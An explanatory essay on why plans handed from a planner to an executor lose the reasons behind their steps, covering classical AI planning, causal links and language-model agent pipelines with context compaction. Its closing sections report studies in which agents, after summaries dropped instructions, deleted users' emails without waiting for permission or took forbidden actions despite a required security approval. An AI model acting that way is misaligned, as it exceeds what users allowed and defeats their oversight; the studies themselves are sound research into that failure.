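# Why written plans lose the reasons behind their steps, and how executors fail at unforeseen obstacles

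## Planners, executors and the plan that passes between them

Planning means choosing a course of action before acting. Someone who plans a dinner and then cooks it already knows what the leeks were for if the shop has none. In many settings, though, one agent plans and another acts. A dispatcher assigns routes in the morning and drivers follow them; a controller on shore sends a mission to an underwater vehicle; one language model writes a list of steps and another works through it. The *planner* is the agent, human or machine, that chooses the steps, and the *executor* is the agent that carries out steps it did not choose. The *plan* is the record of steps that the planner gives the executor. The *handoff* is the moment when the task passes from planner to executor, along with whatever the planner has written down for the executor.

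An *obstacle* is a state of the world that the plan did not provide for and that makes a step impossible, useless or harmful. A web search that returns nothing can be an obstacle, as can a current that pushes the underwater vehicle off course. An executor that meets an obstacle can carry on with the plan unchanged, change the plan without going back to the planner (*local repair*), or stop, report the obstacle to the planner or a person, and wait for an answer (*escalation*). *Replanning* means making a new plan, or new remaining steps, from the state now reached. The planner usually does this, often after an escalation.

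*Intra-Robot Replanning and Learning for Multi-Robot Teams in Complex Dynamic Domains* (Cooksey, 2019), a Carnegie Mellon University robotics thesis, describes two of these habits in real machines. The underwater vehicles rose to the surface, messaged the central controller and waited for a new plan. The soccer robots kept executing a team plan that was already failing, because in a match some action can be better than none. Cooksey proposes that the robot pick a prepared fix and then return to the original plan. Cooksey calls this replanning locally, which is local repair in the terms above.

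### The classical picture of a plan

Much of the vocabulary for plans comes from early robotics. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a program, then unfinished, for planning the actions of a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program starts with a world model (a set of statements describing the current situation), a goal (a statement that should become true) and a set of operators, one for each kind of action. Each operator has a name, *preconditions* (what must be true before the robot can act) and *effects*. The effects consist of an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that may no longer be true. Statements on neither list carry over unchanged, so the program does not have to prove after every move that the furniture is still where it was.

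In a simplified notation, let S be the set of facts that hold now. An operator *a* applies if Pre(*a*) ⊆ S, and the new set of facts is S′ = (S \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*). A plan is then a sequence of operators in which each one applies in its turn and the last set of facts contains the goal. (The original uses logical formulas and a theorem prover where this version has set inclusion.)

For example, the goal in a house might be "water off". At the start, the key is on its hook, the cellar door is locked and the water is on.

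| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key from the hook | key on hook | key in hand | key on hook |
| Unlock the cellar door | key in hand, door locked | door unlocked | door locked |
| Close the valve in the cellar | door unlocked, water on | water off | water on |

The search that Nilsson and Fikes describe looks for differences between the present state and the goal, and for operators relevant to reducing them. The water is on, and closing the valve would stop it. The valve is behind a locked door, so the door has to be unlocked, which requires a key. By the end of the search, every step serves a later step or the goal. But the solution itself is a sequence of operators, which could be written on a slip of paper as "take the key, unlock the cellar, close the valve". Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, similarly describe traditional plan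 representations as focused on a sequence of actions and their orderings.

If the hook is empty, an executor with the full table could work out that the key matters only for the door, and that a spare key would do as well. The table would not help it decide whether to break the door down. Breaking it would be worth the damage if a burst pipe is flooding the kitchen, but absurd if the planner wanted the water off for a plumber who comes next week. Closing the stopcock in the street would also make "water off" true, but might cut off the neighbours' water. To choose between these options, the executor needs more of the *rationale*, the whole body of goals, assumptions, constraints, dependencies and rejected alternatives behind a step, than its preconditions and effects.

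Nilsson and Fikes also kept operators separate from the routines that move the robot. The program applies operators to a model while it plans, and the routines run later, in the building. Obstacles arise because an operator can succeed in the model while its routine fails in the corridor.

What the executor should do then depends partly on how it treats the plan. *What Are Plans For?* (Agre and Chapman, 1989) contrasts the plan-as-program view, in which using a plan means executing an effective procedure, with the plan-as-communication view, in which it is more like following instructions in ordinary language. If the plan is a program, an empty hook causes an error, and there is no next line to run. A person who reads the slip as a message will try to work out what its writer wanted, but can do so only as well as the message and their shared background allow. Recent language-model systems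 fall between the two views, because the steps are sentences but the software around them often runs them one after another like lines of code.

### How language-model systems divide the work

A language model becomes an *agent* when software lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a file reader, and feeds the results back to it. Earlier agents ran in a single loop, in which the model picked a tool, read the result, and picked again until it could answer. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023), a post from the company behind a widely used library for building agents, offered an alternative. One model call writes a plan, and a parser splits it into a list of strings, one per step. The software then passes each string in turn to an executor, which is itself a looping agent. The executor treats that single step as its objective and works out which tools to use.

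In the first version of LangChain's module, the planner ran once and nothing revised the plan. LangChain listed revision as future work and said that many of the expected improvements were still largely theoretical. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems securely, treats the module as legacy code that is brittle when a tool returns something unexpected, and recommends the newer LangGraph library instead.

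The obvious addition is a replanner, a further model call between steps. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a simple version built from LangChain components. The executor receives the current task and the earlier observations. After it acts, the replanner revises only the remaining steps, a restriction that took careful prompting to enforce. The process ends when the plan is complete or after 15 steps.

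Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, went further and trained models for the two roles in agents that operate websites. When asked to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The executor reads the page's HTML and turns the first step into a click on a particular link. After each action, it discards page data it no longer needs.

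The main difficulty was training data, because ordinary models had been trained on few examples of plans for websites. Erdogan and colleagues had a demonstrator agent attempt web tasks and used a scoring model to keep the successful runs. A teacher model then worked backwards from each run to a plan that could have produced it, noting which clicks belonged to which step. GPT-4o used these examples to generate 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans, and later another 5,000 for the kinds of task the system had failed.

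Erdogan and colleagues write that an executor with a fixed plan "may blindly follow the steps" when, for example, a search returns no results. Their full design therefore calls the planner again after every action, with the current state and the previous plans and actions as input. In the GitHub case, the first plan could not name the top contributor because the executor had not yet looked it up. Once the executor has opened the right page, the planner writes the name into the next version, so the plan also serves as a memory. Replanning raised the success rate on their main web benchmark by about ten percentage points, but it requires a planner call for each action. They acknowledge the inefficiency and suggest that the executor might one day decide when it needs a new plan.

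### Why builders split the roles

Long tasks are one reason to separate planning from execution. LangChain complained that a single-loop agent's prompt kept growing, because the agent needed more history to stay on course and more instructions to be reliable. Erdogan and colleagues argue that a model tends to lose track of the objective when it must both hold a strategy and pick the next click. Robot teams use a central planner for a related reason: it can gather information from everywhere and coordinate joint actions, which Cooksey notes is often hard for robots that decide independently.

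Cost matters at least as much. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, ran planner–executor teams on five benchmarks and found that the executor cost a median of about six times more per task than the planner, because it rereads the growing transcript of tool results at every turn. In one run on financial documents, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens (word fragments) per task, while the executor read 239,071. Using a cheaper model as the executor can therefore save money. On a set of mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6 planning for the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.6% at about 11 cents per task, while Claude in both roles scored 80.2% at $1.28. However, this arrangement also means that the weaker model is the one that encounters obstacles.

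People can also inspect a written plan before an executor carries it out. Jiang and colleagues point to the coding tool Cursor, whose plan mode proposes a plan and waits for approval. They also tested a third model as a verifier that reads the plan and can send it back for revision. On a tool-use benchmark, the best team of three reached 83.8%, against 80.4% for the best team of two, but the verifier brought a clear gain only where it was a better planner than the model whose plan it checked. Its instructions had it check whether the plan covered the request, whether the executor could run each step, and whether later steps used outputs from earlier ones, but not whether the plan gave reasons for its steps.

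### The one-way information problem

Whether a change to the plan is a good one depends on both the planner's reasons and the facts that come to light only when the executor reaches the failing step. If the executor finds the cellar key missing from its hook, breaking the door is right if the planner wanted the cellar open because the kitchen is flooded, and wrong if it wanted the cellar open for a plumber coming next week. The planner knows its reasons when it writes the plan, but the obstacle has not happened yet or is out of its sight. The executor sees the obstacle but never received the reasons, because only the plan passes between them, in one direction and before the obstacle is known. Neither agent therefore has enough information to choose the repair when the obstacle appears.

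The problem of plans losing their reasons predates language models by decades. In the RAND paper *Planners' Workbench*, Hayes-Roth, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1981) observed that planners generally keep only the final decisions and discard the rationale, and that the people who have to replan are typically not the people who made the plan.

Jiang and colleagues (2026) prompted the planner to write a plan so complete that the executor needs "ZERO judgment calls", with an exact tool and exact arguments for each step and branches for success and failure where the outcome is uncertain. They did not ask for the reason behind any step. They told the executor to try another tool or argument if a call fails, to find missing values itself, and not to stop and ask. The executor must therefore use judgment to repair failures, even though the plan was meant to make judgment unnecessary. For many failed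 calls this is harmless, because any tool that fetches the same file will do. It goes wrong when two tools look interchangeable but the planner had a reason to prefer one. The branches help with failures that the planner foresaw, but not with obstacles, which by definition the plan did not provide for.

Replanning lets information pass back to the planner, and how much it helps depends on what is sent and when. In Plan-and-Act the planner gets the current state after every action. In *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026), a system for search tasks, the executor reports its status once it has an answer, and the planner can then reflect and revise the plan, for instance after an impasse. An executor that has to choose what to report, or when to ask for a new plan, must do so without the reasons that would show which facts matter. When the planner is a language model, replanning is usually a fresh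 call, which has the earlier call's reasons only if the software stored them and passed them on. A model given only the old plan and the current state may be in much the same position as RAND's replanners, who inherited a plan that somebody else had made.

### Bad plans and weak executors

Some failures of a planner–executor team have causes other than missing reasons. The plan may have been wrong from the start. If the cellar valve controls the heating, even a perfect executor with the key would leave the water running. Or the executor may be unable to carry out a correct step, and turn the right valve the wrong way. The one-way problem is present when the executor would have chosen a sound repair if it had known the reasons, and the planner would have chosen one if it had seen the obstacle.

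Jiang and colleagues offer a way to tell which role limits a team. They take a weak and a strong model for each role, run all four combinations, and average what each upgrade adds over the two orders in which one could make them (a Shapley value, in the language of game theory). With *a* for accuracy, W for weak, S for strong and the planner's letter first, the planner's share is

φ_P = ½(*a*_SW − *a*_WW) + ½(*a*_SS − *a*_WS),

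and the executor's share φ_E follows by exchanging the roles. On questions about financial documents the four accuracies were 28.7% with both models weak, 20.0% with only the planner strong, 60.0% with only the executor strong and 57.3% with both strong. That gives −5.7 points for the better planner and +34.3 for the better executor. On a clinical-records benchmark the result turned round, with 29.0 points for the planner and 3.0 for the executor.

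These figures help decide where to spend money, but they cannot isolate a fault in the handoff. A stronger executor may score better because it guesses the missing reasons well, and the whole gain would be counted as better execution. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) comes closer because it models the handoff explicitly and separates a bad choice of planning mode from a failure to keep to the declared mode during execution. But keeping to the plan is the wrong standard when a step is blocked, because the plan's purpose may require departing from it. A direct test would hold both models and the steps fixed, block a step, and vary only whether the plan includes the reasons for its steps.

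## What the rationale of a step consists of

Hayes-Roth and colleagues use the example of a dispatcher at an invented firm, the Whole Earth Moving Company, to explain what a plan leaves out. Each morning the dispatcher assigns heavy-equipment operators route plans from a catalogue that other people wrote. The dispatcher checks each plan before passing it on, because moving a bulldozer is expensive and some of the plans are out of date.

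One Friday, a bulldozer has to go from Santa Monica to the junction of Topanga Canyon Road and Ventura Boulevard. The catalogued plan is to take the coastal route, except on sunny days when school is out, which call for the inland route. The dispatcher also knows that President Reagan's motorcade will drive up the Pacific Coast Highway that morning, as it does most Fridays. The plan doesn't mention motorcades, and they have no obvious connection to school holidays or sunshine.

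The connection is in a conversation between two planners, Smith and Jones, which the catalogue does not record. They preferred the coastal route because it is the shortest, shorter routes are faster, and travel time mattered most. Then Smith remembered that people head for the beach on sunny days when the children are off school, and that this "makes a mess of the Coast Highway". Hayes-Roth and colleagues draw four propositions from the conversation. Justifying the plan requires all four, but the plan contains only parts of two.

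| | Proposition | What the catalogued plan keeps of it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Prefer the coastal route if it is the most efficient, otherwise the inland route | The two routes and which one to prefer |
| (b) | The coastal route is the most efficient when traffic on the highway is normal | Nothing |
| (c) | People driving to the beach make the traffic unusually heavy | Nothing |
| (d) | People drive to the beach when school is out and the day is sunny | School and sunshine, but not the beach |

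A dispatcher who has all four can see from (a) and (b) that the coastal route is best only in normal traffic. The dispatcher learns from experience that (e) celebrity motorcades make highway traffic unusually heavy and (f) presidential motorcades take place on Friday mornings. The dispatcher adds both to the rationale and changes the plan so that operators also go inland on Fridays.

The new plan has the same defect as the old one, because it uses "Friday" as a proxy for the motorcade, just as the old plan used sunshine as a proxy for beach traffic. If the president stays in Washington one weekend, or leaves on a Thursday, a dispatcher who has only the revised plan will choose the wrong route and have no way of noticing the mistake.

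Hayes-Roth and colleagues concede that a clever dispatcher who knew the coast road might guess that the plan was about traffic, but argue that guessing is much harder with most organisational plans, which take weeks or months to prepare and combine the work of many people. That is plausible, but they describe no trial with working dispatchers. The bulldozer example illustrates what a missing rationale is, but it cannot show how often one causes damage.

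### What a full record would hold

Hayes-Roth and colleagues want a rationale to contain everything the planners considered, under four headings:

- goals, both those the organisation pursues and those it rejected, along with general policies such as keeping costs down;
- candidate parts of the plan, accepted and rejected, including actions, resources and conditions such as the day of the week;
- the data and assumptions that went into the planning, and where they came from (the coastal route is 17 miles long, longer routes take longer, the executive vice-president wants costs kept low);
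- the relations among all of these, for instance that one statement is necessary or sufficient for another.

Taken together, these make up an argument that the plan will achieve its purpose.

Two small programs that the RAND group built show why the relations matter. DEMO stores only which statements depend on which others. In its record of the bulldozer plan, eleven statements depend on "today is Friday" and eleven on "school is out", so the two look equally important. WAND also stores how statements combine. Its record shows that Friday is enough by itself to send the bulldozer inland, while a school holiday is enough only if the sun is shining, which a dispatcher would need to know on a rainy day in the holidays.

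A rationale can also show that a plan has lost its justification even when nothing visibly blocks it. Suppose fuel prices soar and fuel replaces travel time as the main concern. The highway is still open, and the operator can drive the coastal route as before. But when a user of WAND marks the assumption about travel time as false, the program no longer treats either route as justified, because the planners had chosen both on the basis of travel time. The coastal route may still be the right one, since it is the shortest and so probably uses the least fuel, but nobody has made that argument yet. The record shows that any replacement must be efficient, and a fuller version would list the routes the planners had rejected, one of which might suit the new conditions.

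Policies such as keeping costs down are particularly easy to lose. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold while the plan runs but that no step brings about. In the cellar example, one constraint would be leaving the neighbours' water on. The slip of paper doesn't mention the neighbours, because nobody has to do anything about them as long as the plan works. They matter only when the key is missing and the executor considers using the stopcock in the street.

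### Causality, dependencies and decisions

Polyak and Tate, who surveyed planning programs from the 1960s to the 1990s, divide rationale differently. *Causality* covers why a step is in the plan, meaning what it achieves for a later step or for the goal. *Dependencies* are the links that make some parts of a plan succeed or fail together. *Decisions* are the choices behind the plan, including the options the planner rejected and why. Polyak and Tate admit that causality and dependencies overlap considerably.

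Their example of dependencies comes from Philip Hayes's 1975 work. A robot has to push two boxes together, but its plan leads through a door that turns out to be locked. Hayes's program keeps a graph that links each step to the decision that introduced it, and each decision to the later ones that depend on it. The program traces the impossible step back to the decision responsible. It deletes that decision, another that depended on it, and the three remaining steps that the two had produced. It can then plan a route through another room and keep the rest of the plan. A simpler program would return to an earlier choice and discard all the work done after it, including parts unrelated to the door.

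Dependencies can also show who is responsible for a repair. In a planning language that Tate developed, whoever writes a plan can mark how each of a step's conditions will be met. For example, a carpet layer needs a clean floor, and sweeping it is part of the job. The carpet layer also needs a floor to exist, but building one is someone else's responsibility. An executor with these markings would know to sweep a dirty floor, but to stop and report a missing one. An executor told only to "lay the carpet" has to rely on common sense, which people have about floors but software may not have about, say, a missing database table.

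Hayes's graph shows which steps to discard when the door is locked, but not why the planner chose that door over the other route. That explanation belongs to the decisions, which Polyak and Tate say planning researchers had given the least attention by 1998. They suggest borrowing a format from engineering design, in which designers record the question, the options and the criteria that counted for or against each option. For the bulldozer, the question is which route to take, the options are coastal and inland, and the criteria are length, time and cost. If the dispatcher later learns of a third route along surface streets, they can judge it by the recorded criteria.

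People seem to exchange this kind of information unprompted when they plan together. Polyak and Tate cite a 1993 study by Gross and colleagues in which two people worked out a plan over a microphone. They never conveyed the plan simply as a set of actions, but also named goals, mentioned relevant facts and objected to each other's proposals. Because they were still making the plan, the study does not show what they would have written for someone who only had to carry it out.

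### Causal links and threats

Causality is the part of a rationale that researchers have worked out most precisely. A *causal link* records that one step brings about a condition that a later step needs. In the STRIPS notation used earlier, it is a triple ⟨s, p, w⟩ in which step s comes before step w, p ∈ Add(s), p ∈ Pre(w), and no step between them makes p false. The initial state can replace s if p was true from the start, and the goal can replace w.

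A *threat* to the link is a step t that makes p false and could fall between s and w under the plan's ordering. The planner can remove the threat by moving t before s or after w.

*Threat-Removal Strategies for Partial-Order Planning*, a set of slides, uses changing a tyre as an example. Loosening the nuts requires the car to be on the ground, which it is at the start. Jacking up the car therefore threatens the link between the initial state and the loosening, so it has to come after the loosening. Removing the flat tyre requires the car to be in the air, so lowering the car threatens the link between the jacking and the removal, and has to wait until the tyre is off.

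The finished list gives the steps in the right order but does not show which parts of the order matter. Fetching the spare wheel might be second on the list, but the executor could do it at any time before the wheel is needed. Suppose the nuts have rusted in place. The executor sprays them with oil and, to save time, jacks up the car while the oil works. This looks like a sensible local repair, and the list alone gives no reason against it. The causal link gives a reason, because it shows that the car must still be on the ground when the executor loosens the nuts.

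Even so, the link records only that turning the nuts requires the car to be on the ground. It omits the reason, which is that the ground stops the wheel from turning. An executor who knew this could leave the car on the jack and have somebody press the brake pedal, at least on a wheel that the brake holds. What a causal link can explain therefore depends on how detailed the planner's model of the actions is. *Toward a Theory of Qualitative Reasoning about Plans* makes the related objection that causal links require a full list of preconditions and effects for every action, which in many fields nobody has, and that they leave out several relations within a plan that people may want to document.

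### When a causal link gives the wrong reason

Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, argue that causal links can mislead even when the model is complete. Several robot systems explain a step by treating its causal link as a purpose, so that the robot does A in order to achieve p, which makes B possible. Lindner and Olz imagine a robot that has to serve a can of coke and make sure there is coke in the fridge, which has room for only one can. The robot serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling requires an empty fridge, and serving empties it, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling. Treating that link as a purpose gives the misleading explanation that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge.

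An executor that believed this could make a silly repair. If the guest no longer wanted a drink, it might still take the can out, just so it could put another one in. The plan includes refilling only because serving the coke creates a need for it, so if nobody takes the can, both steps can be dropped.

In another case, a robot passes close to a person, which counts as a breach of manners, and then apologises. The passing is the reason for the apology, but the plan contains no causal link between them, because apologising has no precondition. If the robot could avoid passing close by taking a wider corridor, the executor couldn't tell from the causal links that it could drop the apology.

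To deal with both cases, Lindner and Olz separate facts that make a step possible from facts that make it necessary, which they call *demanders*. Let a plan consist of the steps A₀, …, Aₙ₋₁, and let e be a fact that holds just before step Aₜ. Then e is a demander of Aₜ if, had e been false then, some selection of the steps after Aₜ, in their original order, could have reached the goal. The empty fridge is a demander of the refilling, because with coke in the fridge the robot would already have finished. The breach of manners is a demander of the apology, even though it is not a precondition. A precondition that is not a demander is a *proper enabler*. Enabler links and demander links then replace the causal links, depending on which role the condition plays.

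The roles depend on the goal as well as the steps. In one of their examples, a robot carries a chair from the office to the hallway. If the goal is to have the chair in the hallway, its initial location in the office only enables the step, but if the goal is to get the chair out of the office, that location demands the step. The robot moves the same way in both cases, but if boxes are blocking the hallway, putting the chair in the room next door would achieve only the second goal.

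The extension makes explanations harder to compute. A program can find ordinary causal links in polynomial time, but Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, and they expect the computation to grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Computing and wording the links took 120 milliseconds in their demonstration, which used a three-step plan in which a robot asks someone to open a laboratory door, drives through, and asks someone to close it. They left the question of which explanations people prefer, and when, to later work.

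When a robot serves coffee with a glass of water, either one satisfies the goal of having served a drink, and the links also do not show which one the planner meant as the drink. If there is no coffee, the executor has to know this to decide whether the water alone is enough. Lindner and Olz think that working this out would take broader knowledge of how people serve coffee.

Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati (2023), in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*, point out that a step can have a causal link and still be superfluous, for example because the fact it establishes was already true. Under their stricter test, a step is *well-justified* if the plan fails without it. This test rules out redundant steps, but also steps intended as backups. If a traveller sets two alarm clocks, the plan still works on paper if either one is removed, so neither is well-justified.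 An executor short of time might then skip one, although the planner wanted two because alarm clocks sometimes fail. A model that assumes every alarm clock rings can't represent that reason.

Despite these objections, causal links are still widely used to justify the steps of a plan, as Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) report in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*. They list as an open question how a system should account for events that its model did not capture, and many obstacles are such events.

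### Detailed instructions, bare goals and later justifications

Adding detail to the steps does not supply their rationale. If the catalogue had listed every turn and speed limit between Santa Monica and the valley, the operator would have been less likely to get lost, but the dispatcher would have known no more about whether a motorcade matters. Listing exceptions does not supply the rationale either. The clause about school and sunshine covers only the one case Smith thought of, whereas a note that the coastal route is best only in normal traffic would have been shorter and would also have covered motorcades, marathons and roadworks.

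A bare statement of the goal, such as "Get the bulldozer to Topanga and Ventura," has the opposite fault. It allows any route but leaves the dispatcher to redo all of Smith and Jones's work. Hayes-Roth and colleagues also describe a summary for a busy boss, which is roughly to take the more efficient of the two routes to keep costs low. This summary resembles the intent statements in military orders, which give a plan's purpose separately from its steps. It would probably be enough on the morning of the motorcade, since the dispatcher knows how motorcades affect traffic. It would be less useful after the rise in fuel prices, because it omits the assumption that efficiency means saving time.

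A justification composed afterwards is harder to tell from a rationale, since it may be sound. Lindner and Olz describe how a program can infer causal links from a finished plan by searching backwards from each precondition for the nearest earlier step that produces it. If two earlier steps produce the condition, the program links it to the nearer one, even if the planner intended the other. This is often good enough for causal links, because whether a step makes a condition true depends on the action, not on the planner's intentions.

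Decisions are much harder to reconstruct, including when someone asks a language model afterwards why it chose a step. Suppose Smith and Jones had considered the surface streets and rejected them because one bridge could not bear the weight of a bulldozer. Anyone with a map could later correctly explain why the coastal and inland routes are good choices, but the explanation would not mention the bridge, because the route over it is not in the plan. If both routes were closed, the dispatcher could read that explanation, find no objection to the surface streets, and send the bulldozer over the bridge.

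## Why the reasons drop out when a plan is written

Smith and Jones knew about the beach traffic when they wrote the bulldozer's catalogue entry and could have recorded it in one more sentence. Some planners omit such sentences through carelessness, but careful planners do so too, partly because of how planning works and partly because of what a list of steps can contain.

### Planning ends in choices

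A planner compares routes, looks up distances, drops an option and stops once it has chosen what to do. It then writes down only the chosen steps, because the executor can start work without knowing how they were chosen. Hayes-Roth and colleagues observed that the planning programs of their day likewise concentrated on producing the final actions rather than on recording the decisions that led to them.

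### Several reasons for one step

An executor often can't work out the reason for a step from the step itself. For example, a driver with a heavy load might be told to "take the coastal route" and then find the coast road closed. The planner may have chosen the coast because it is shorter, because a bridge on the inland route can't bear the load, or because the firm has a permit for the coast only.

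| Reason for the coastal route | Sensible response to the closure | Result of simply going inland |
|---|---|---|
| It is shorter | Go inland and accept the delay | A late arrival |
| The inland bridge cannot bear the load | Wait, or split the load | A damaged bridge |
| Only the coast has a permit | Wait, or apply for an inland permit | An illegal journey |

If the three reasons are equally likely, the driver's uncertainty, in Shannon's measure of information, is

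H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits,

or a little more than one and a half yes-or-no questions. Reading the instruction again doesn't reduce it, because the planner would have written the same four words in each case. If reasons can combine, so that the coast might be both shorter and the only road with a permit, there are seven possibilities and up to 2.81 bits are missing.

The number of missing bits does not measure the possible damage. Suppose the planner chooses the coast route for its length 90% of the time and for each of the other two reasons 5% of the time. The written plan then omits only about 0.57 bits. A driver who always assumes length was the reason will usually be right, but one time in twenty will take the load over the weak bridge.

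*KVMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for language-model agents, makes the same point about summaries. If two different histories are shortened to the same text, an agent that has only the text cannot tell which history produced it. To be sure of keeping the details that will matter, the writer would have to know in advance what will go wrong.

### What the planner decided against

Rejected options are even harder to recover. If no step uses the inland bridge, the planner may have judged it too weak, never thought of it, or had no need for it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) describes a similar gap in computer programs. Calling a program simple or well structured means comparing it with others that would have done the same job, and those exist only in the programmer's understanding.

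Decisions to leave something out are especially easy to lose when a language model summarises its own work. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When an agent's history nears this limit, the software typically asks the model for a summary, deletes the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this *context compaction*, and in effect the agent hands its work off to itself. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), summarising is the default in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

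Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing command-line tools under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. The agent could recover its progress by rereading its own files, but staying off the internet produces no file to reread. These figures come from only two tools. In recorded sessions with real users, though, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

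In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a message such as "continue" prompted it to resume, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had lost the instruction to wait. Across their wider tests, the compaction methods kept 17% of such instructions on average, although one model's rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Both studies counted lost instructions, but the reasons for them are probably lost more often, since an agent can obey an instruction without knowing the reason.

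### What seems too obvious to write

Agre and Chapman give directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions are to go left out of the door to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right. They leave out that Essex Street has no sign near the crossing, that a fence forces a short detour, and that a parking lot comes before the first right. Three people who did not know the area got there without difficulty, although the missing sign bothered them.

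Leaving such things out is sensible, but people mostly do it without noticing. Agre and Chapman also studied videotapes of pairs playing cooperative arcade games. A player who heard "Turn left!" might first carry on to the next doorway, or turn right to shoot a monster, and still count as following the instruction. Agre and Chapman doubt that the players could have listed their shared understandings, even if they had to. A planner that wants to write down everything the executor might not know has the same difficulty, because it is least likely to think of the things it takes for granted.

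### The cost of an explanation

Suppose a planner needs ten minutes to record a reason that would save the executor an eight-hour day if a certain obstacle came up. Recording it saves time on average if the chance of that obstacle is above 10/480, or about 2%. In general, a reason is worth recording when p·v > c, where p is the chance that the executor will need it, v is the time it would then save, and c is the time it takes to write and read it. The planner rarely knows p, and a long plan may have hundreds of reasons behind it, most of which nobody will need. Even in the RAND group's WAND program, recording a single inference about the coastal route required typing a rule with three assumptions and a conclusion.

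Writing down the reasons takes the planner time and helps the executor only if something goes wrong. Naur makes a similar argument about building flexibility into programs, which takes work immediately but has a benefit that depends entirely on future events. Reading the reasons takes time too, and a dispatcher who reads a page of them every morning gains nothing from it on most mornings. A language-model executor, which rereads its transcript at every turn, may process the same page many times.

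### What the software throws away

Software for language-model agents can also lose reasons through the format of its plans and summaries. LangChain's list of steps had no separate place for a reason. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) used a compaction prompt in an experiment that has headings for the task, the rules, the work done, findings, approvals and next steps, but none for why the agent chose those steps. Its instructions also limit the summary to facts the model saw, which might lead the model to leave out a judgment it made between two options.

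Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the reasons may exist as text at first, but some software later deletes this text to save space. When Salle and colleagues removed it before each summary, GPT-5.4's score at reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. The researchers ran each setting twice on each of three papers, so chance may explain some of the difference between models.

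Subagents often start with no history. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build other AI agents, and in one setup an orchestrator passes coding work to a subagent. Each call opens a new conversation, so the subagent has only the files in the shared workspace and what the orchestrator writes under "task" and "context". In one case the orchestrator did not mention that a document would arrive in a field named file_data. The subagent's code tried three other names and never read the contract it was supposed to review. On the compliance task, programs with this kind of handoff loss averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. A field name is a fact rather than a reason, but the orchestrator would have to pass on a reason through the same two pieces of text.

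When summarising an agent's history, models also tend to overemphasise the parts that repeat, whether or not they matter later (*You don't need long context*, 2026). This makes reasons more likely to be left out, since an agent may open a file fifty times but explain only once why it chose that file.

The origin of a statement can also be lost. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent continuing from a summary cannot tell which entries it had confirmed and which the summariser had inferred. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on an entry in the summary. Agents presumably act on summary entries in successful runs too, so the count does not show how often an entry misleads.

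### Notes written from notes

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge is lost when agents pass on notes, using 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played a world eight times and remembered everything. In another, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, which lost 19% to 48% of the single agent's gain over an agent with no information.

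To find the cause, Liu varied what each note's writer could read and what the next agent received. The table gives average scores out of 5 for one model, gpt-6.1-sol, in the last four games on the ten worlds where its loss was greatest.

| What the next player has | What the writer of the note has read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A note of 300 characters | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of 300 characters | The record of every game so far | 3.47 |
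| The full record of earlier games | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory (one agent plays all eight) | No note | 4.24 |

Cutting the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by a further 1.82. Liu's explanation is that writers record what they have already worked out and leave out observations that don't make sense yet, so a later agent cannot combine those observations with its own. Asking the writer to record evidence or keep a list of open questions changed little. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that Codex itself tells users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

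The full record contained what the agents saw and did but not their reasoning. A fresh agent that read it still did about as well as one that had played every game. Losing the reasoning therefore seems to do little harm when the evidence survives and points to one answer. In the coastal example, the evidence fits three answers, so a record of the planner's actions might not be enough.

A planner usually knows why it chose a step, though Liu's agents often did not. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using invented office tasks. For example, a reviewer correctly finds that a document still needs security approval before it is sent. A second model call then writes the handoff, and an executor without access to the full policy acts on it.

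When the handoff kept the finding intact, the executor never took a forbidden action. After several simulated rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the problem as a reason to stop, and the executor took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Handoffs that left the approval for someone downstream to resolve weakened the finding less often, in 76.7% of cases, but led to forbidden actions more often, in 60.8%.

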